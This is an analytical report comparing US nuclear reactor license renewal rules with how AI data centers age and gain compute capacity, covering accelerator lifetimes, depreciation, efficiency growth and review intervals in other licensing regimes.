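The NRC also changed the rule because its general maintenance rule, adopted in July 1991, made a separate check on active parts look redundant, and because it wanted renewal to be predictable enough for utilities to plan around. Utilities pressed for changes too. A law firm acting for Northern States Power sent the NRC its recommendations in November 1992, and of the 42 responses to the proposed rule, 27 came from plant owners and three from public interest groups.

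Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the change "has not been precipitated by any realization about reactor aging and safety". The NRC answered that it now understood aging better, as a continuous process with no technical link to the date on a license. That is a fair reason to abandon the search for "unique" degradation, but it doesn't by itself show that existing programs would catch everything else. The NRC's evidence for that was its experience of how well owners maintained active equipment.

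### What carries forward without review

When the NRC renews a reactor license, it carries forward the plant's entire current licensing basis without reopening it. It does this because it holds that its ordinary oversight already keeps plants acceptably safe, with the possible exception of some kinds of aging and perhaps a few other matters that arise only in the extra years. It also holds that the same licensing basis must apply after renewal, in the same manner and to the same extent as before.

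Aging can undermine only the part of the licensing basis that concerns physical equipment. The NRC therefore sees no reason to re-examine other requirements, such as those for security guards or radiation monitoring, just because a license is about to expire.

Public Citizen wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to collect each plant's licensing documents and check that the owner was complying with them, to prevent "fraud and abuse". The commission refused, saying the documents were already on file and open to the public. It did not claim that every plant always complied. Its inspectors presume they will find violations, and if renewal work turns up a problem that affects the plant now, section 54.30 requires the owner to fix it under the existing license.

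### Who watches the rest between renewals

The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, covers most of what the renewal review leaves out. Owners must set performance goals for important equipment and monitor it against them, or show that preventive maintenance keeps it in order. They must evaluate the results every refueling cycle, and at least every 24 months. The NRC relied on this rule in 1995 before it had taken effect, as two commenters complained. The agency pointed to five pilot inspections under the new rule and to earlier inspections, which had found maintenance programs generally adequate but weak at tracing the causes of repeated failures and following trends.

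Owners do not have to submit their maintenance programs for approval. NRC inspectors check a sample of equipment and expand the sample when they find a problem. Owners must keep their safety analysis report up to date, including facts about the plant's surroundings such as how many people live nearby. A separate process under 10 CFR 50.59 governs changes to what the report describes.

The NRC can impose new requirements at any time, but its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits this. Unless a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or for compliance with existing rules, the agency must generally show that the change would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. These limits still apply during license renewal, so renewal does not require an old plant to meet the standards for a new one.

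An improvement that was not worth its cost for a plant with ten years left might be worth it for one with thirty. One commenter asked the NRC to reconsider, at renewal, all its decisions not to require such improvements. The agency replied that it had looked back at 139 safety issues it had closed without requiring changes, and only three seemed to need another look given twenty more years of operation. It confirmed its decision on two and was already reconsidering the third for other reasons. This is decent evidence that the old decisions hold for a first renewal, but little evidence about operation to year eighty or beyond, which the NRC did not examine.

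When an owner discovers after renewal that it should have included a part in the review, paragraph 54.37(b) requires it to describe, in the next update of the safety analysis report, how it will manage that part's aging. Two commenters thought this demanded more detail than the summaries required at renewal. The NRC replied that the extra detail was appropriate because no application had covered these parts.

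### Who may object, and to what

The scope of the review also sets the scope of any public hearing. Someone who thinks a plant's emergency plan is out of date, or that its owner is breaking the rules, normally cannot raise the matter in a renewal case and has to petition the NRC to act against the owner or change the agency's regulations. In 1994 commenters asked the NRC to reconsider the population density around each plant, the condition of every plant at year forty, and the equipment officials need to advise the public during an accident. The NRC declined to make any of these a general requirement for renewal.

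The NRC argued that a problem that matters now should not wait for a renewal application that may be years away or may never come. This is sound as far as safety goes, but a petition is a weaker tool than a hearing, and renewal is one of the few times when the owner needs something from the regulator and must make its own case. People who live near a plant therefore lose some influence under the NRC's arrangement, even if the plant is no less safe.

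Opponents can also challenge a renewal through the environmental review, though the NRC settles much of that review in advance too. It relies on a generic study of all plants, which it revised in 2024. Of the 80 issues in the study, the agency resolved 59 for every plant at once, including the risk of a severe accident that damages the reactor core. It rated the impact of such accidents "small" because they are very unlikely, though their consequences would be serious.

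Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club sued, arguing that the NRC had not properly considered how aging parts and climate change would affect the probability of an accident. At the October 2025 hearing, Judge Patricia Millett wondered how an accident assessment could be reasonable if it covered past risk rather than "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025).

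The three judges nevertheless ruled unanimously for the NRC on July 21, 2026. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the court, relied heavily on the safety margin in the study. The newer risk estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious figures that the agency had already called small in 1996. The groups challenging the NRC had offered no estimate to suggest that climate change could use up such a margin.

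The groups wanted the NRC to assume that parts would fail more often as they aged. The agency had assumed a constant failure rate, because Part 54 and the maintenance rule are meant to keep it constant. In a 2012 case about leaks from spent fuel pools, the same court had refused to let the NRC answer an environmental question merely by pointing to its own compliance program. Garcia said this case was different because the NRC had studied the accidents themselves and used its programs only to support one assumption. That distinction is reasonable, but the environmental review still depends on the aging programs working as intended. The court also stressed that the Supreme Court now requires judges to defer to agencies on the depth of environmental studies, so its ruling establishes that the NRC's choice was lawful without establishing that the estimate is right.

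The judges noted several ways people can still raise a problem at a particular plant. An opponent can ask the NRC to waive a generic finding by showing special circumstances, or in some cases intervene with evidence about that plant. Owners must disclose any new and significant information they know of, and the NRC has said it will revisit the generic study every ten years. Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026) called the decision "a shocking disregard" for worsening weather.

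The environmental review may soon become even narrower. Two weeks before the ruling, the NRC proposed limiting these reviews mainly to radiological effects and some related chemical hazards, which fall within its own powers, the National Law Review reported. Under the proposal, the agency would also stop publishing draft environmental studies for public comment.

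## How often is the equipment in an AI data center replaced?

The usual answer is every three to five years. That is a reasonable guess for the accelerators, although many stay in use for longer, and it is far too short for the building and its power supply. Even for accelerators, the figure mixes up four different lifetimes:

- the working life, which ends when the chip fails;
- the earning life, which ends when the chip costs more to run than it brings in;
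- the accounting life, over which the owner writes off the purchase price;
- the training life, during which developers use the chip to train the largest models.

Most of the figures people cite are accounting lives, because companies publish those. The refresh cycle, the time between installing a generation of accelerators and replacing it, depends more on the earning life and the training life, for which there is much less evidence.

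### How long a chip keeps working

Chips wear out as heat and current gradually slow the transistors, break down the thin insulation inside them and shift metal in the wiring. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025), an investment newsletter article, quotes a research review that describes this aging as a growing concern for newer chips with very small features.

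Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training their Llama 3 models on about 16,000 H100s, an Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022. They traced 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. At that rate, faults of these two kinds would affect about 9 percent of the chips in a year. Many faults probably need only a reset or a repair, but even if each one destroyed a chip, about six in ten chips would still be working after five years.

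Operators can therefore deal with failures one machine at a time. CoreWeave rents out accelerators, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes software that looks for early signs of trouble so that the company can repair or replace a machine before it delays a customer's work.

Cloud companies also announce when they will retire old machines. MBI Deep Dives quotes another newsletter, Applied Conjecture, on the dates for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft scheduled machines using three Nvidia chip models launched between 2014 and 2016 for retirement in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after the chips launched. It scheduled machines with a later chip, the V100, for retirement in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. These figures somewhat overstate the life of any one machine, because Microsoft did not install them all on launch day. Still, they are evidence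 against the idea that accelerators are worthless after three years.

### What companies assume in their accounts

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's "useful life", management's estimate of how long the company will use it, instead of charging it all against the first year's profit. A $300,000 server costs $50,000 a year over six years, $60,000 over five, or $100,000 over three. A longer estimate raises reported profit in the early years, even though the server is the same.

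In its annual report for 2025, Amazon (2026) gives a useful life of five to six years for servers and network equipment. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* generally give six years, and CoreWeave also uses six. Meta (2025) announced a life of 5.5 years for certain servers and network assets. Microsoft's range of two to six years, which Hudson Labs extracted from its filings, is too wide to be of much use here.

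These lives used to be shorter. According to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft wrote off their servers over three or four years until the start of the decade. That may be where the lower end of the common figure comes from.

| Company | Useful life of servers and network equipment | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment, January 2025 |
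| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6, fiscal 2023 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6, 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5, January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5, January 2023 |

Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, which reduced that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. A year later it cut the figure back to five for some servers and network equipment, which added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, in a note that did not identify the equipment. That explanation suggests that much of it was accelerators.

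Meta lengthened its estimate of server life in the same month that Amazon shortened its own. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $1.00 to earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Both decisions can be legitimate. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that under US accounting rules, each company bases its estimate on how it expects to use its own equipment, so estimates can vary with workload, cooling and data center design.

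For a regulator, the larger problem is that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta publish one assumed life for ordinary servers and accelerators together. An ordinary server that stores files or runs websites may well last six years, but that is little evidence of how long an H100 will last. CoreWeave's figure is more useful because most of its business is AI work, but the company is young and had not yet owned much of its equipment for six years. Two of its smaller competitors are more cautious. Nebius writes off its servers over four years and Lambda over five, and theCUBE Research expects the biggest companies to settle on five as well. Alphabet warns investors in its *Risk Factors* that advances in technology could change the lives it assumes.

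### Burry and Nvidia

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the big cloud companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI hardware over too many years. He believes they replace it every two to three years, and estimated that using that period in their accounts would lower their combined earnings for 2026 to 2028 by more than $176 billion. Nvidia replied that its customers spread the cost over four to six years, based on how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them.

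Nvidia has a financial interest in this question because it sells the chips, and it was defending the accounting choices that Burry disputes. Burry's figure of two to three years may describe how soon companies want newer chips, but the Azure dates suggest that companies keep the old ones.

Resale prices are a more independent test. The National Law Review cites a Wall Street Journal report that H100 systems were selling for less than half the price of new ones by year three. This fits a six-year depreciation schedule better than a three-year one, so it supports Burry less than it may seem to. After three years, a company using a six-year life would value a server at half its cost, while one using a three-year life would value it at zero. The resale figure also suggests that value falls faster at first than the accounts assume. The National Law Review says companies could allow for this by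 charging more depreciation in the early years.

### When a chip stops paying for itself

Chris Brightman of Research Affiliates, an investment firm, gives the most detailed estimate of a short earning life for AI hardware. He concludes that the hardware loses its value over about three years, as reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026). By his figures, an H100 chip made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

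Brightman calls a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price. This is the right test for someone deciding whether to buy a chip. An owner has already spent the money, so it should keep the chip running as long as the revenue exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. In an invented example, a four-year-old chip earns $8,000 a year and costs $3,000 to run, while depreciation and capital add another $9,500. The owner records a loss of $4,500 a year, but would lose $9,500 if it switched the chip off.

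Limited electricity is the strongest reason to replace a chip sooner. Tully writes that chipmakers offer far more computing per watt every year and that the largest cloud companies are short of power. If a site already uses all the electricity it can get, an old accelerator takes power that a new one could use to do more computing. The owner has to compare what the old chip earns with what a new one would earn on the same power, after paying for the new chip. A site with spare power can add new chips and keep the old ones. One data center could therefore replace an accelerator after three years while another keeps the same model for seven.

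Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees with Brightman and told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and network equipment last five to six years. CoreWeave's contracts partly support the longer figure. At the end of 2025, its committed customers had signed up for about five years on average, mostly under contracts that require them to pay whether or not they use the capacity. But they could be wrong about how long they will want it.

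### From training to running models

The training life is the shortest of the four. Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months but moved to a yearly cycle in late 2024, according to Rihard Jarc, an investment writer quoted in MBI Deep Dives. CoreWeave was already running Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems by the time of its 2025 report, and it expected to be among the first to install the next platform, Rubin. Developers competing to train the largest models want the newest chips because a slower training run can delay them by months.

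theCUBE Research estimates that an accelerator trains the largest models for one to two years. It then spends two years on inference, which means running finished models, for customers who need quick answers. In its fifth and sixth years it works through large batches of requests that nobody is waiting for. MBI Deep Dives gives an example of an A100, the generation before the H100, that a company buys for training in 2021, moves to fast inference in 2024 and gives bulk work from 2026. An old chip that is always busy can do bulk work more cheaply than a new one that is often idle.

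Jarc thinks companies should write off their chips over one to two years. Jonathan Ross, the founder of the rival chip company Groq, would use one year. MBI Deep Dives counters that a large cloud company can use old accelerators for many other tasks, from video processing to scientific simulation, while a specialist may have only a few other uses for them. The newsletter's author worried about long useful lives in early 2025 but changed his mind after readers objected.

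The timetable for moving chips between jobs is an analysts' model, and nobody in this dispute has published a year-by-year record of how a large group of chips was used. The timetable also depends on demand. Jarc argues that demand for H100s has held up partly because AI companies sell their services below cost, which can continue only while investors pay for it. Microsoft kept older chips for seven years or more, but there were far fewer of them than companies are buying now. Around 2030, the owners of today's accelerators will all be looking for less demanding work for them, and there may not be enough.

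A chip moved from training to inference remains part of the facility's compute capacity. If the site has enough power, new chips add to that capacity. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers and trains it on the ones that score well, so an old chip running the model to produce those answers is also helping to train it. CoreWeave offers customers a single cluster for training, inference and reinforcement learning. This overlap would make a license condition that covered only "training chips" difficult to enforce.

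### Replacement in portions

Operators rarely replace everything at once. If a fleet stays the same size and each machine lasts L years, its owner replaces about 1/L of it each year, so a five-year life means about a fifth. Most AI fleets are growing quickly, which means that most of their machines are young and fewer are due for replacement. If purchases grow by a factor r every year, the share of the fleet that reaches the end of its life in a given year is:

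share = (r − 1) / (r<sup>L</sup> − 1)

| Life of each machine | Share replaced each year, steady purchases | Share replaced each year, purchases growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 21% |
| 4 years | 25% | 12% |
| 5 years | 20% | 8% |
| 6 years | 17% | 5% |

Microsoft's accounts provide a rough check. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft charged $34.3 billion of depreciation on its property and equipment, but its accumulated depreciation rose by only $25.0 billion. When a company disposes of an asset, it also removes that asset's accumulated depreciation from its books, so the difference of about $9 billion is roughly what Microsoft originally paid for the equipment it disposed of, assuming that equipment was fully depreciated. Even if all of it was servers, network equipment and software, that is about 7 percent of what Microsoft owned in that category at the start of the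 year. The category grew by more than 60 percent that year, so the result is roughly what the formula predicts for a life of five or six years.

Brightman, by contrast, says that only about a third of the industry's spending goes to expansion and most of the rest to replacement. He probably defines replacement differently, since he seems to count the value that chips lose each year as something the owner must replace, even while the chips are still running.

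The 1/L rule works for a large fleet but less well for a single hall, because an operator may fill a hall with one generation of chips and later remove them all at once. Suppose a campus has five halls, the operator fills one each year, and each generation lasts five years. From the sixth year on, the operator replaces the chips in one hall each year, so the campus always has chips of five different ages and no single replacement date. A regulator who planned to review the campus whenever "the chips" were replaced would review it every year if one hall counted, and never if all the halls had to be refitted at once.

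### Buildings, power and cooling

Companies write off the rest of a data center much more slowly. Amazon writes off buildings over as much as 40 years, and Alphabet over 7 to 40. In July 2026, at the start of its 2027 fiscal year, Microsoft raised the accounting life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. Its finance chief attributed the change to the company's experience and expected use of the buildings, CFO Dive reported. Amazon writes off heavy equipment, including the machinery that supports its data centers, over 10 to 13 years. The upper figure was 10 until January 2025, when Amazon also shortened the life of some servers. CoreWeave, which leases many of its sites, writes off data center equipment and improvements over up to 12 years, or over the remaining lease if that is shorter.

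These categories are broad, and none of the companies gives a separate life for transformers or cooling. Engineers generally expect a large transformer to last 30 years or more, switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits) 20 to 30 years, and large cooling machines 15 to 25 years. Backup batteries wear out sooner. Operators replace network switches along with the accelerators, because a new generation of accelerators usually needs faster connections. Amazon and Alphabet give switches the same range of lives as servers.

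Short-lived equipment accounts for a large share of what these companies have paid for their property. At Microsoft, servers, network equipment and software made up $216 billion of $432 billion in June 2026. At Meta, servers and network assets made up $98 billion of $234 billion at the end of 2025, and the $234 billion included $51 billion of unfinished construction, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. At Alphabet, servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of technical infrastructure, and data center land and buildings make up the rest, according to edgar.tools. The share is highest at CoreWeave. *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, by Cape Fear Advisors, calculates from a 2026 filing that $26.6 billion of the company's $31.4 billion of working equipment was on the six-year schedule.

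New chips can also force changes to equipment that has not worn out. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a rack of four servers needs about 40 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 system puts 72 accelerators in one rack and draws about 120 kilowatts. A hall with 12 megawatts for its racks can power 300 of the older racks or 100 of the newer ones. Since the total power demand and heat are the same either way, the transformers, main switchgear, backup generators and much of the outdoor cooling equipment can stay.

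The operator has much more to rebuild inside the hall. The cables, breakers and power supplies that serve each rack have to carry three times as much power. Air cannot practically remove 120 kilowatts of heat from one rack, so the operator needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers to cool the chips with liquid. The floor may need strengthening, because a full rack weighs more than a tonne. If the operator also wants more than 12 megawatts, it has to enlarge everything back to the grid connection, which can take years.

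Some operators will find it cheaper to put new accelerators in a new building and leave the old ones where they are. They could then keep the chips in an old hall with modest power and air cooling well after they would have replaced them in a newer hall.

| Layer | Lifetime | Basis | Rebuild when power per rack rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, training the largest models | 1 to 2 years | theCUBE Research's estimate | Replaced anyway |
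| Accelerators, earning more than they cost to run | About 3 to 7 years | Disputed; depends on power and demand | Replaced anyway |
| Accelerators, written off in the accounts | 4 to 6 years | Company policies | Replaced anyway |
| Accelerators, still working | 7 years or more for some | Azure retirement dates | Replaced anyway |
| Network switches | 5 to 6 years | Amazon's and Alphabet's accounts | Usually replaced with the accelerators |
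| Power and cooling inside the hall | 10 to 13 years | Amazon's accounts for heavy equipment | Yes |
| Large outdoor cooling machines | 15 to 25 years | Engineering rule of thumb | Only if total power rises |
| Main switchgear | 20 to 30 years | Engineering rule of thumb | Only if total power rises |
| Large transformers | 30 years or more | Engineering rule of thumb | Only if total power rises |
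| Building | Up to 40 years | Amazon's and Alphabet's accounts | Sometimes the floor |

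## What would a reactor-style renewal review find in a data center?

A reviewer who applied the NRC's renewal rules to a data center would examine the building, the cables and the cooling pipes but skip the AI chips. The NRC designed these rules (Part 54) to find wear in parts that owners keep for decades. In a data center, the chips that operators replace matter more, because each new generation can do more computing on the same electricity.

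### The renewal tests, part by part

Applied strictly, the review would cover nothing in a data center, because Section 54.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits it to equipment that helps to prevent or contain a nuclear accident. To adapt the review, a regulator would first have to decide which data center functions matter. If it counted everything that keeps the chips powered, cooled, connected and physically secure, a part would stay in the review only if it worked without moving or changing state and the operator did not replace it on a schedule.

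| Part | Moves or changes state? | Replaced on a schedule? | Aging management review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | No | No | Yes |
| Buried power cable | No | No | Yes |
| Cooling pipes | No | No | Yes |
| Transformers | Yes, by an NRC ruling | No | No |
| Backup batteries | Yes | Usually | No |
| Network switches | Yes | Usually, with the accelerators | No |
| Accelerators | Yes | Usually, every few years | No |

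Transformers are the doubtful case because Part 54 doesn't list them as either passive or active. When New York State raised the question at Indian Point, the NRC's licensing board ruled that they were passive and that the owner, Entergy, needed a plan for monitoring them. The commissioners reversed that ruling. An NRC spokesman told WAMC, a public radio station, that transformers counted as active because they power on and off periodically. That reason seems to apply to cables too, but the regulation lists them as passive.

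A reactor-style review would exclude accelerators because they are made of transistors, which change state as the chip computes, and because operators replace them every few years. The second reason applies only if operators replace chips on a fixed schedule, rather than running each one until it stops paying for itself. The first reason applies either way. The metal plate that carries coolant across a chip is a small heat exchanger, which Part 54 treats as passive, so the review would cover it unless the operator replaced it along with the chip on a fixed schedule.

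The parts left to review have the least to do with any danger from AI models. A corroded pipe or a cracked cable can stop the computing, which costs the operator money but harms few people outside. The building is a partial exception, because its walls and doors help protect model weights from theft. If a license also required a way to cut the power in an emergency, reviewers would skip the breakers that did it, as they skip a reactor's control rod drive, because both are active parts. The maintenance rule covers such parts in reactors, but data centers have no equivalent.

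A reactor renewal also requires the owner to revisit safety calculations that assumed a fixed operating period, but this step would add little to a data center's review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes a calculation only if it assumed at least as many years as the current license, but fewer than the plant would reach after renewal. If a data center with a forty-year license sought twenty more years, its operator would have to revisit a fifty-year calculation for the foundations. The operator would not have to revisit a thirty-year calculation for a transformer or a five-year one for a chip, because the NRC expects reactor owners to deal with shorter periods during the license.

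During a review, Part 54 requires the applicant to report changes to the licensing basis that materially affect the application, every year and again at least three months before the review is due to end. An operator who refitted a hall with new accelerators halfway through the review would probably have nothing to report, because the application would not have covered accelerators.

### More computing on the same power

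A reactor license limits how much heat the reactor may produce. At Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, the limit is 3,612 megawatts for each of the two units, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2024) evaluation of the plant's renewal application. Replacing a pump does not change that limit. The limit also stays the same as safety margins shrink, for example when neutrons make the reactor vessel's steel brittle.

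In a data center, replacement resets the wear to zero and raises the capacity. The arithmetic takes two steps:

accelerators = power available to computing / power per accelerator, with its share of the server

compute capacity = accelerators × speed of each

A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment, not counting cooling, could house three successive generations of Nvidia chips: the H100, the GB200 and the Vera Rubin. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. A 72-chip GB200 rack uses about 1.67 kilowatts per chip, based on the rack power in AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers*. Nvidia rates a 72-chip Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts on its highest power setting, or 3.15 per chip.

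The speeds below are peak figures in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Those for the H100 and GB200 come from DataCrunch, a cloud company, and those for Vera Rubin come from Nvidia. They are "dense" speeds, calculated as if the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's GB200 page gives an FP8 speed twice as high, calculated as if the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

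The last column shows how long each version of the site would take to complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ten times the threshold in the 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. The times are based on chips averaging 40 percent of their peak speed. A lower percentage would lengthen all three runs by the same factor.

| Generation | Accelerators on 100 MW | Speed of each, FP8 (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) | Site capacity (10<sup>20</sup> operations per second) | Days for the run |
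|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80,000 | 1.98 | 1.6 | 183 |
| GB200 | 60,000 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 96 |
| Vera Rubin | 31,700 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 52 |

The site's capacity rises to 3.5 times its earlier level, and the run takes less than two months instead of six. The power stays the same and the number of accelerators falls by 60 percent, so an inspector who counted chips would conclude that the site had shrunk.

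The gain depends heavily on the number format. FP16 stores each number in sixteen bits, which is slower but more precise. The same calculation in FP16 gives a different picture:

| Generation | Speed of each, FP16 (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) | Site capacity (10<sup>20</sup> operations per second) | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 366 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 193 |
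| Vera Rubin | 4.0 | 1.3 | 228 |

In FP16, replacing GB200s with Vera Rubin chips would lower the site's capacity by about 15 percent, because each new chip is only 1.6 times as fast in this format and uses nearly twice the power. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, sees this as evidence that Nvidia is putting most of its effort into lower-precision formats. Developers often mix formats when they train a model, so the result for a real run would probably fall between those in the two tables. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will train one very large model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. This implies about twice as much training per megawatt, which is close to the FP8 result, though the projection comes from the company selling the chips.

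Different servers would change the counts somewhat. A design for eight-chip Vera Rubin servers in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* uses about 3.5 kilowatts per chip, which would mean about 10 percent fewer chips than in the table. But Nvidia says 40,000 of these chips can fit in 100 megawatts if the operator uses Nvidia's power-management system, which moves unused power between racks. The company advertises up to 40 percent more chips on the same site power, but warns that training allows less of this than inference does. An existing site with enough cooling, network capacity and space could add chips between refreshes without removing any.

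### How fast a fixed site grows

For longer periods, the calculation needs only a yearly growth rate:

capacity after t years = C × (1 + g)<sup>t</sup>

Here C is the starting capacity and g is the yearly improvement in computing per watt. The research organization Epoch AI put g at 40 percent in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and its *AI energy use* still gives roughly that figure. At 40 percent, a site on fixed power has 5.4 times its original capacity after five years, 29 times after ten and about 840 times after twenty. The formula gives 700,000 times after forty years, the length of a first reactor license, but that is too long to trust the trend.

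The three Nvidia generations allow a rough check of Epoch AI's rate. The H100 and Vera Rubin are about four years apart, so the FP8 figures imply growth of 37 percent a year and the FP16 figures about 13 percent. Epoch AI compared chips in FP16, so its rate may already be too high for that format. A regulator using such a rate would have to specify the format in the license.

The formula also assumes that the operator always has the newest chips. An operator might instead replace a fifth of the fleet each year, with each age group using the same amount of power. If g is 40 percent, the site would then have about 57 percent of the capacity it would have with only new chips. Once this pattern is established, capacity still grows by 40 percent a year, so gradual replacement delays the growth but doesn't reduce its rate.

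### Better algorithms on the same chips

A site can also do more with the chips it already has when algorithms improve. Researchers measure that improvement by how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a given test score. If the amount halves, the same site can reach that level in half the time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates into an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half was split equally among three estimates based on training. In two of them, one for language models and one for image recognition, the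 computing needed for a fixed result halved every eight or nine months. The third, which included only improvements that work equally well at any scale, was 9 percent a year.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a site if they lasted. The algorithm columns assume that the operator never replaces a chip.

| Years | New chips, g = 40% | Algorithms, low | Algorithms, central | Algorithms, high |
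|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 2.5× | 7.5× |
| 3 | 2.7× | 3.5× | 16× | 430× |
| 5 | 5.4× | 8× | 100× | 24,000× |

Even the low estimate is slightly faster than the improvement in hardware. The two effects multiply, so a site that also received new chips could do about 44 times as much after five years on the low estimate and about 540 times as much on the central one. The low and high columns are too far apart to set a license term from them. "100 times" means that the site could reach the old result with a hundredth of the computing, not that its model would be 100 times as capable.

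Other research leaves the rate of algorithmic progress just as unsettled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one scale and found faster progress than earlier studies, though its results were broadly consistent with theirs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found slower progress, with a total gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. That works out to about 2.3 times a year instead of 2.7, so the annual rates are closer than the totals.

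*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that the gains depend on scale. For very small training runs, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in the decade, less than the 32-fold gain its authors would expect from hardware. If that pattern holds, the large sites that a license would cover gain the most from new algorithms. Most of the progress also came from one change, the switch from older language models to the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's systems. A smooth yearly rate may therefore hide long periods of little progress and sudden jumps.

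### Whether the comparison is fair

A nuclear engineer might object that the NRC never meant renewal to catch changes in power. Owners must seek a license amendment for those, and the increases have been modest, up to about 20 percent of a reactor's original power. On this view, Part 54 can hardly be faulted because a review modeled on it would miss a new generation of chips.

The objection is right about reactors. The NRC can keep its renewal review narrow because the power limit and ordinary oversight deal with the rest. But that is a reason not to borrow only the license term and the aging review for data centers. Without a limit on compute capacity, an operator could increase a site's capacity several times over in one term and still pass the renewal review.

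Even the full reactor system would miss improvements in algorithms. A megawatt of heat is the same today as it was when Comanche Peak opened in 1990, but the same computing capacity can do more each year as algorithms improve. An operator who applied for an amendment before every chip refresh would have no reason to apply when a researcher elsewhere published a better training method. The NRC limited renewals to twenty years partly so that it could take account of new knowledge about aging. The same reasoning supports a fixed but much shorter term for data centers, because knowledge about algorithms changes far faster than knowledge about how steel ages.

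## How do other licensing systems set their review intervals?

Britain and France license nuclear sites with no end date and review them every ten years. The NRC has stopped setting an end date for most research reactors. Outside nuclear power, US registrations for laboratories that hold dangerous germs last up to three years, and US export licenses usually last four. The US government is also replacing three-year security approvals for its own computer systems with continuous monitoring.

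### Nuclear licenses with no end date

A British nuclear site license can last from construction to the final clean-up. It "remains in force for an indefinite period", according to *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). However, ONR grants a new license and revokes the old one if another company takes over the site, the boundary expands, or the operator wants to add a type of nuclear installation that the license does not cover. This takes a few months in simple cases and can take over a year for a new installation. Smaller modifications stay under the existing license, but ONR can require the operator to get its consent first.

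France also authorizes reactors without a time limit, but the operator must review each one every ten years. *1300 MWe Nuclear Reactors*, a booklet from the French regulator ASNR (2025), explains that the review is used to set the conditions for the next ten years. ASNR can suspend a reactor between reviews if there is serious and imminent danger.

Both countries use the periodic safety review, a broad reassessment of a plant at fixed intervals, whatever the length of its license. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described the method in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) and has since drafted a revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. The draft divides the review into 14 subjects, including aging, plant design, accident analyses, emergency plans, and the organization and safety culture of the company that runs the plant. A US renewal review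 does not reexamine most of these subjects.

The IAEA gives ten reasons for reviewing a plant about every ten years. In that time, safety standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change, small modifications may add up to a large one, and operators may learn something new from an accident elsewhere. Staff leave, managers reorganize, and people build houses or factories near the plant. The agency adds that if reviews were further apart, operators would lose the people who remember the last one.

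Some new reactor designs would let the owner replace the whole core or an entire reactor module. In the same draft, the IAEA says that such replacements should not set the date of the review, because the rest of the plant and its surroundings keep changing on their own schedule. That is true of data centers too, but a new generation of accelerators can double a site's compute capacity, while a replacement reactor module would normally have the same power as the old one.

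Where a plant has several identical modules, the IAEA prefers one review of all of them, even if some are only a few years old. The same approach would at least give a campus of five data halls, each with chips of a different age, a single review date.

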